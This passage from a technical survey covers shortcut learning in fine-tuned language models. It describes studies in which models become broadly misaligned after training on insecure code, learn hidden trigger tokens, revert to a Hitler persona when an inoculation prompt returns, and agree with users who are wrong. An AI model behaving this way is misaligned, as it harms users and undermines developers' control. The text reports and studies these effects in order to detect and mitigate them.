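| JTT | None | About two training runs | The first model's errors are mostly minority examples | Fails if the first model fits everything |
| Product of experts | None by hand, if a program can compute the cue | ERM plus a small model | The cue is known and separate from the core attribute | Weaker than DFR on CivilComments |
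| Interpolated learning | None | ERM plus a small model | The small model misclassifies minority examples | Mislabelled examples can enter the mix |

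## Shortcuts in models fine-tuned to write text

Researchers designed the remedies in the table above for classifiers, which pick one label from a short list. A model fine-tuned to write text learns from whole answers, so it can learn their tone, length and point of view even if the engineer only wants it to learn their content. The spurious cue may be a property of the prompt that triggers a certain kind of answer, or a property of the training answers that the model carries over to unrelated prompts.

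Groups are also harder to define. If every training answer has the same persona (the kind of character who seems to be writing), the majority fraction is 100%, so there are no minority examples to upweight. The engineer may not know the persona is there.

### Planted correlations under three training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers word by word, using cross-entropy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a chosen one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Let $r(y)$ be the logarithm of how many times more likely the model has become to write answer $y$ since training began. DPO minimises:

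$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_w) - r(y_l)]\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. It compares $r(y)$ with a baseline $z_0$, an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall. If good and bad answers are weighted equally, the loss is $1-\sigma(\beta[r(y)-z_0])$ for a good answer and $1-\sigma(\beta[z_0-r(y)])$ for a bad one.

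DPO's loss depends on the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer. If only the chosen answers contain a date, the model can easily reduce the loss by adding dates, so one might expect DPO to be especially prone to such cues.

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared the three methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They planted a correlation in either 10% or 90% of the training data and tested the models on a wider range of questions. The table gives accuracy at 10% and then at 90%, averaged over the three models.

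| Task | What the good answers had in common | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | "The", "number" or "in" | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Arithmetic | A result from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions about a passage | A certain word | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Questions about a passage | A date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
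| Questions about a passage | Found in the last 70% of the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions about a passage | Always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Following instructions | A vocabulary of three words | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

Two more instruction tasks had scores too close to zero to be informative.

The planted words and dates barely changed accuracy. The largest losses came when the planted pattern replaced the correct answer, as "no answer" did. A model could add unnecessary dates to every answer without losing accuracy, so counting the dates would better test whether it had learned the cue.

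Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the preference methods (DPO and KTO) suit arithmetic and that SFT suits questions about a passage. SFT was more accurate on those questions in most conditions, but it lost the most accuracy when the correlation became stronger. The comparison is uneven because SFT ran for three epochs with a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO ran for one epoch at 0.000003. DPO may have been more stable only because it changed the models less.

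The study that ranked 37 text features tests more directly what a text-writing model learns. Using an earlier list of 21 features, the researchers taught models to behave differently on two classes of passage, for example by writing cheerfully for one and gloomily for the other. As in the classifier contests, the two features conflicted in the test passages. In every pair where one feature was clearly stronger, the models' behaviour favoured the feature that a classifier preferred. Based on the reported scores, the models followed that feature in about 90% of answers under both SFT and DPO, so the training method had little effect on which feature they learned.

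### Cues in preference data

Developers can also use preferences to train a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn to write higher-scoring ones. In the same study, a reward model trained on data where quality correlated with style also relied on the stronger feature. A cue in the preference data can therefore affect every model trained with that reward model.

*UNMASK* searched for such cues in RewardBench 2, a benchmark of human preferences with six parts. Its pipeline ran separately on each part and looked for patterns that distinguish chosen from rejected answers:

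- In the part called Focus, nine of the ten strongest patterns did not depend on particular words. Most concerned length and formatting, and they marked the rejected answers.
- In Ties, length predicted the preference with an odds ratio of 2.0, even though the designers meant this part to be neutral.
- In Factuality, the preference was linked to headers, and in Math to an opening in the style of a teacher.
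- In Safety, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161.
- In Precise IF, which concerns exact instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests.

These are correlations in the data, and the researchers didn't test whether any reward model uses them. Some may be legitimate. Refusing a harmful request is often the right answer, so the pattern in Safety may be part of what the benchmark should reward. Length and headers are more suspicious because an answer can be longer or have more headers without being more accurate. An engineer could test a reward model by reformatting an answer and comparing the scores.

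### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

The order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech can also act as a cue. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The second question is nonsense, but its parts of speech are in the same order.

To study this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each subject area had its own sentence patterns, all worded neutrally to state only that two things were associated. At test time, the researchers either kept a fact's usual pattern or used one from another subject area. The table shows the instruction-tuned models' accuracy with the usual pattern and then with the other one.

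| Wording of the test sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words in the same pattern | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new pattern | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

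Accuracy fell by about half when the pattern came from another subject area, and the drop was no smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. Replacing words with antonyms barely changed accuracy as long as the pattern stayed the same. But the models usually failed when the words were random, so the pattern alone was not enough.

The neutral wording makes the size of the effect hard to interpret. A sentence that only associates a person with something doesn't specify whether the answer should be a birthplace or an occupation. Only the pattern indicated which fact to give, so part of the drop may come from this ambiguity.

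Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of training instructions. When the pattern changed, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 85% to 48% on the sentiment of Twitter posts and from 61% to 46% on an NLI task, with synonyms in place of the original words. Llama 4 Maverick's NLI accuracy fell only from 84% to 81%.

### Surnames and confident mistakes

A cue can also lead a model to invent facts. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created profiles of 20,000 fictional people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined the attribute; otherwise, the attribute was random. They trained small language models on half of the people, then asked about people the models had never seen.

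Many methods for detecting invented answers rely on a model being less certain when it is guessing. As $\rho$ rose, these methods became much less accurate, and so did classifiers trained on the model's activations. Models trained to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people refused less often when the surname cue was strong, and they also recalled fewer facts about people they did know. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

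A model's confidence cannot be used to detect when it is guessing from a cue. In the paper's theoretical model, labels are 1 or −1, and the cue predicts the label correctly 99% of the time in part of the input space. The ideal output there is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, even for an example the model has never seen. A detector that flags outputs below a cutoff of less than 0.98 will miss all of these guesses. Wang and colleagues proved that certain kernel methods, which approximate very wide neural networks, approach this output as the dataset grows.

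If new people follow the same pattern, most of these guesses will be right. The confident mistakes are about the minority whose attributes don't match their surnames, so a group shift makes these mistakes more common. The researchers also tested larger models, including GPT-5, on factual questions. The models were more confident when the things named in the question and their answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, but appearing together is only a rough measure of a spurious correlation.

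### Emergent misalignment as a shortcut

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) argue that this behavior is a learned shortcut.

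Their argument begins with how the training data came about. The instructions for generating the code asked for subtle flaws, as if a malicious programmer were hiding them. Every example therefore combined the task with a malicious persona. If $p$ stands for a persona, a model's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has the probability:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\, P(p \mid x)$$

Before fine-tuning, the probability of a persona, $P(p \mid x)$, depends on the prompt, so a child's question might elicit a teacher persona. Fine-tuning makes the malicious persona more likely, and nothing in the data limits this change to prompts about code.

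The best evidence is a control experiment by Betley and colleagues, who kept the insecure code but presented it as teaching material. The broad misalignment did not appear. The control changes the suspected cue while keeping the task the same, much like swapping the prefix in TextLen.

Emergent misalignment is harder to explain when the training data contains no obvious malice. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced it by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. They hypothesise that the model perceives malicious intent in this data anyway. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalisation as contested.

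The effect also appears under other training schedules. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the schedule and found that every strong run that was better aligned on other topics also had a higher training loss. They could partly predict the pattern of misalignment from the model's activations before fine-tuning. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that a network's initial state helps determine which features it uses.

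### GRASP: finding the direction and blocking it

If a persona is a shortcut that nobody has labelled, an engineer needs a way to find it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues look for it in the weight changes made by LoRA. Their method, GRASP, uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, ordered by size. Each part responds to one direction $v_i$ in the input and writes along one direction $u_i$ in the output. GRASP has four steps:

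1. Fine-tune with LoRA as usual, and save the change $\Delta W$ to each weight matrix.
2. Compute the top singular vectors, $u_1$ and $v_1$, of each change.
3. Discard the LoRA weights and start again from the pretrained model.
4. Fine-tune on the same data, but before each update, remove the part of the gradient $g$ that lies along the saved direction:

$$g \leftarrow g - (u_1^\top g\, v_1)\; u_1 v_1^\top$$

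For example, let $u_1$ and $v_1$ both be $(1, 0)$, and let the gradient have rows $(3, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$. The formula changes the 3 to 0 and leaves the other entries unchanged.

LEACE deletes a concept from the model's vectors, whereas GRASP keeps what the pretrained model already represents along the blocked direction and only prevents new learning there. A little new learning can still occur because the optimiser rescales gradients after the projection. In one experiment, the average share of the weight change along the blocked direction fell from 0.718 to 0.015.

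The theory behind GRASP splits the gradient for each training example into a spurious part, an average task part and noise:

$$g_i = \alpha_i\, u_S v_S^\top + \mu_T + \xi_i$$

It makes three assumptions:

- **The spurious part is coherent.** It has the same direction in every example, and only its strength $\alpha_i$ varies. The average strength is $\bar{\alpha}$.
- **The task is complex.** Its average gradient $\mu_T$ is spread about evenly over $r_T$ directions, and the noise $\xi_i$ averages out, with a typical size of at most $\tau$.
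- **The spurious part dominates.** Its strength $\bar{\alpha}$ is much greater than both the overall size of the task part, $\|\mu_T\|_F$, and $\tau/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of examples.

The argument for the third assumption is that a pretrained model can already write code but doesn't expect a malicious author, so the malicious persona should produce larger gradients.

Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 states that the top singular vectors nearly match the spurious direction. Let the match $M$ be $|u_S \cdot u_1|$ times $|v_S \cdot v_1|$, which is 1 when the directions are identical. Then:

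$$1 - M \;\le\; \frac{2}{\sqrt{r_T}} \cdot \frac{\|\mu_T\|_F}{\bar{\alpha}} + O\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{N}\,\bar{\alpha}}\right)$$

If the spurious part is five times as large as the task part and the task has 16 directions, the first term on the right is 0.1, so the match is at least 0.9 in a large dataset. If the two parts are equally large and the task has four directions, the theorem guarantees nothing, even with more data, because more data shrinks only the last term.

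### Three experiments and a comparison with concept ablation

The main alternative is concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. It removes a labelled concept from the model's activations during fine-tuning. If $d$ is a unit vector in the concept's direction, each activation vector $h$ becomes $h - (h \cdot d)\,d$. The model then has to learn the task without using that direction. One version finds candidate directions with principal component analysis (PCA), and another with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that splits activations into many separate features.

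In the first experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They tested each model on 800 answers to eight general questions. The labelled-direction method in the table uses GRASP's projection, but finds the direction by comparing activations for answers that a judge model had marked as aligned or misaligned. Task performance is the percentage of new coding prompts for which the model wrote insecure code, which is what the training data was meant to teach.

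| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | Not listed | 84.8% |
| CAFT with SAE | 2.4% | Not listed | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

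GRASP removed all the measured misalignment. Its task performance was similar to CAFT's after two epochs and came close to ordinary LoRA's only after a third. The misalignment measured for ordinary LoRA depends heavily on whether incoherent answers are included. It was 59.1% with them and 4.0% without them.

The second experiment fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 7,049 conversations containing subtly wrong medical advice. GRASP lowered misalignment on general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%, and the model followed the style of the medical data as closely as after ordinary fine-tuning, with a score of 2.28 out of 5. A version of CAFT that used GRASP's directions had 1.3% misalignment but a higher style score of 2.85. GRASP's model gave about 4 misaligned answers and CAFT's about 10, a difference that could easily be chance.

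For the third experiment, the researchers assembled 3,407 Reddit documents about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. They scored the model's answers on other political topics from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning). The average rose from 0.336 before fine-tuning to 0.473 with ordinary LoRA, but only to 0.397 with GRASP. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of the model's financial advice from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.99 with GRASP and 0.77 with ordinary LoRA.

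### Does the spurious part dominate?

The singular values provide a check on the third assumption, which requires the spurious part of the weight change to be much larger than the rest. The largest singular value accounted for 60.2% of the squared size of the weight change in the medical experiment and 63.4% in the political one. If the part corresponding to that value is the spurious one, it was only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as large as everything else combined.

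The proof requires less than this, because it compares the spurious part with the strongest single direction of the task. On average, the top singular value was 2.3 times the second in the medical experiment and 2.8 times the second in the political one. If the second value represents the strongest task direction, the guaranteed match is about $1 - 2/2.3$, or 0.13, for the medical data and 0.29 for the political data, even without noise. This is a worst case, so the real match may be much better, but the theorem does little to establish that.

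The spectrum also can't show whether the top direction represents the persona or the task. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the top singular vectors to monitor newly learned behaviours, both wanted and unwanted. In *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), most of these vectors encoded the intended task. Researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a model that links images and text, on photographs of flowers, and the top vectors corresponded to concepts such as "alpine flowers". Applying GRASP to ordinary fine-tuning data could therefore block what the engineer wants the model to learn.

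Gilligan-Lee and colleagues reply that blocking the top direction removed the misalignment and preserved the coding task, which would be unlikely if that direction had encoded the task. This is their strongest evidence, but it doesn't rule out that possibility. With the labelled direction blocked, the model learned another way to represent the persona by the second epoch, and it might likewise relearn a blocked task along other directions. A useful control would be to block the second singular vector instead and compare the results.

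An engineer with several datasets wouldn't have to assume that the spurious part is the largest. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) deals with a hidden trait that one model passes to another through generated training data. It fine-tunes the same base model separately on several datasets from the same source and compares the weight changes. A trait present in all the data should change the weights by a similar amount each time, while the changes from real skills should vary between datasets.

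### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes only the prompts in the training data. Tan and colleagues and, separately, Wichers and colleagues (2025) add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, fine-tune as usual, and leave the instruction out when they use the model. This is the opposite of naming the intended feature in a classifier's prompt.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on arithmetic questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the opposite effect. The method didn't separate the traits perfectly, since the Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, although this didn't happen with a smaller Qwen model.

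Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. If a model gives Spanish a probability of 1% without the instruction and 99% with it, the instruction makes the cross-entropy gradient about 99 times smaller, because the gradient scales with one minus the probability. Training then does little to make Spanish more likely in general.

The same method, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment for three datasets, including insecure code and unpopular tastes, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The instruction's content mattered, since with insecure code, a similar instruction that didn't mention any flaw in the code had no such effect.

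An engineer doesn't always have to know the exact cue. In another experiment, half of 12,000 code samples were insecure, and the prompts for those samples contained a special token. An instruction describing an assistant that is malicious only when it sees "an unusual token" largely stopped the model from learning the token as a trigger. The engineer would still need to suspect that some token was a trigger.

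The inoculation instruction can itself become a cue. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models whose training data led them to identify as Hitler. Models inoculated by training with an instruction to answer as a famous person of the 20th century never identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but did so 90% of the time when given the instruction again. They gave misaligned answers 2% of the time without a system prompt and 13% of the time with some other prompts. Models trained without inoculation gave misaligned answers 11% of the time without a system prompt.

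In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts brought back more of the unwanted behaviour when their activations were closer to those of the inoculation prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token to mark unsafe training data, and a prompt that negated the instruction often still triggered the behaviour, so wording can matter more than meaning. An engineer should therefore test an inoculated model with the original instruction, paraphrases of it and ordinary system prompts.

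### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts, using its own answers as the target. In bias-augmented consistency training, the model first answers a clean prompt, then learns to give the same answer, including any errors, when the prompt also contains a misleading cue. This resembles the prefix swap in TextLen, except that here the change to the prompt is part of training.

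Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency training methods on models that they had first trained to misbehave. One set of models was trained on conversations about greatest common divisors and learned to agree with users. Every user in the training data proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it, so checking the arithmetic and simply agreeing would both fit the data perfectly. The models were then tested with users who proposed wrong answers.

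Consistency training usually made the models agree with wrong answers more often, and only 25% of 174 runs reduced this agreement. A method that matches the model's activations instead of its answers increased the rate of wrong agreement by an average of 18.8 percentage points. The models had often learned to agree even on the clean prompts, so the training reinforced that behavior. Among Llama models, the average increase was 19.8 points for base models, while instruction-tuned models hardly changed.

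The effect of consistency training depends on what the model has learned. The activation method reduced emergent misalignment by 17.2 points on average. Another experiment used restaurant reviews with a planted cue, in which mentioning the ambiance predicted the rating. There, the methods that generate new training answers had no systematic effect, and half of 173 runs improved. The experiments show that consistency training can entrench a learned correlation, but not that it usually does.

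*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies the answer-matching method to the trigger left by inoculation. The method collects the model's answers without the inoculation prompt, then trains the model to give the same answers with it. This use is more promising because inoculation has already made the answers given without the prompt safer. Before training, an engineer can read a sample of these answers and should leave out any that still show the unwanted behaviour.
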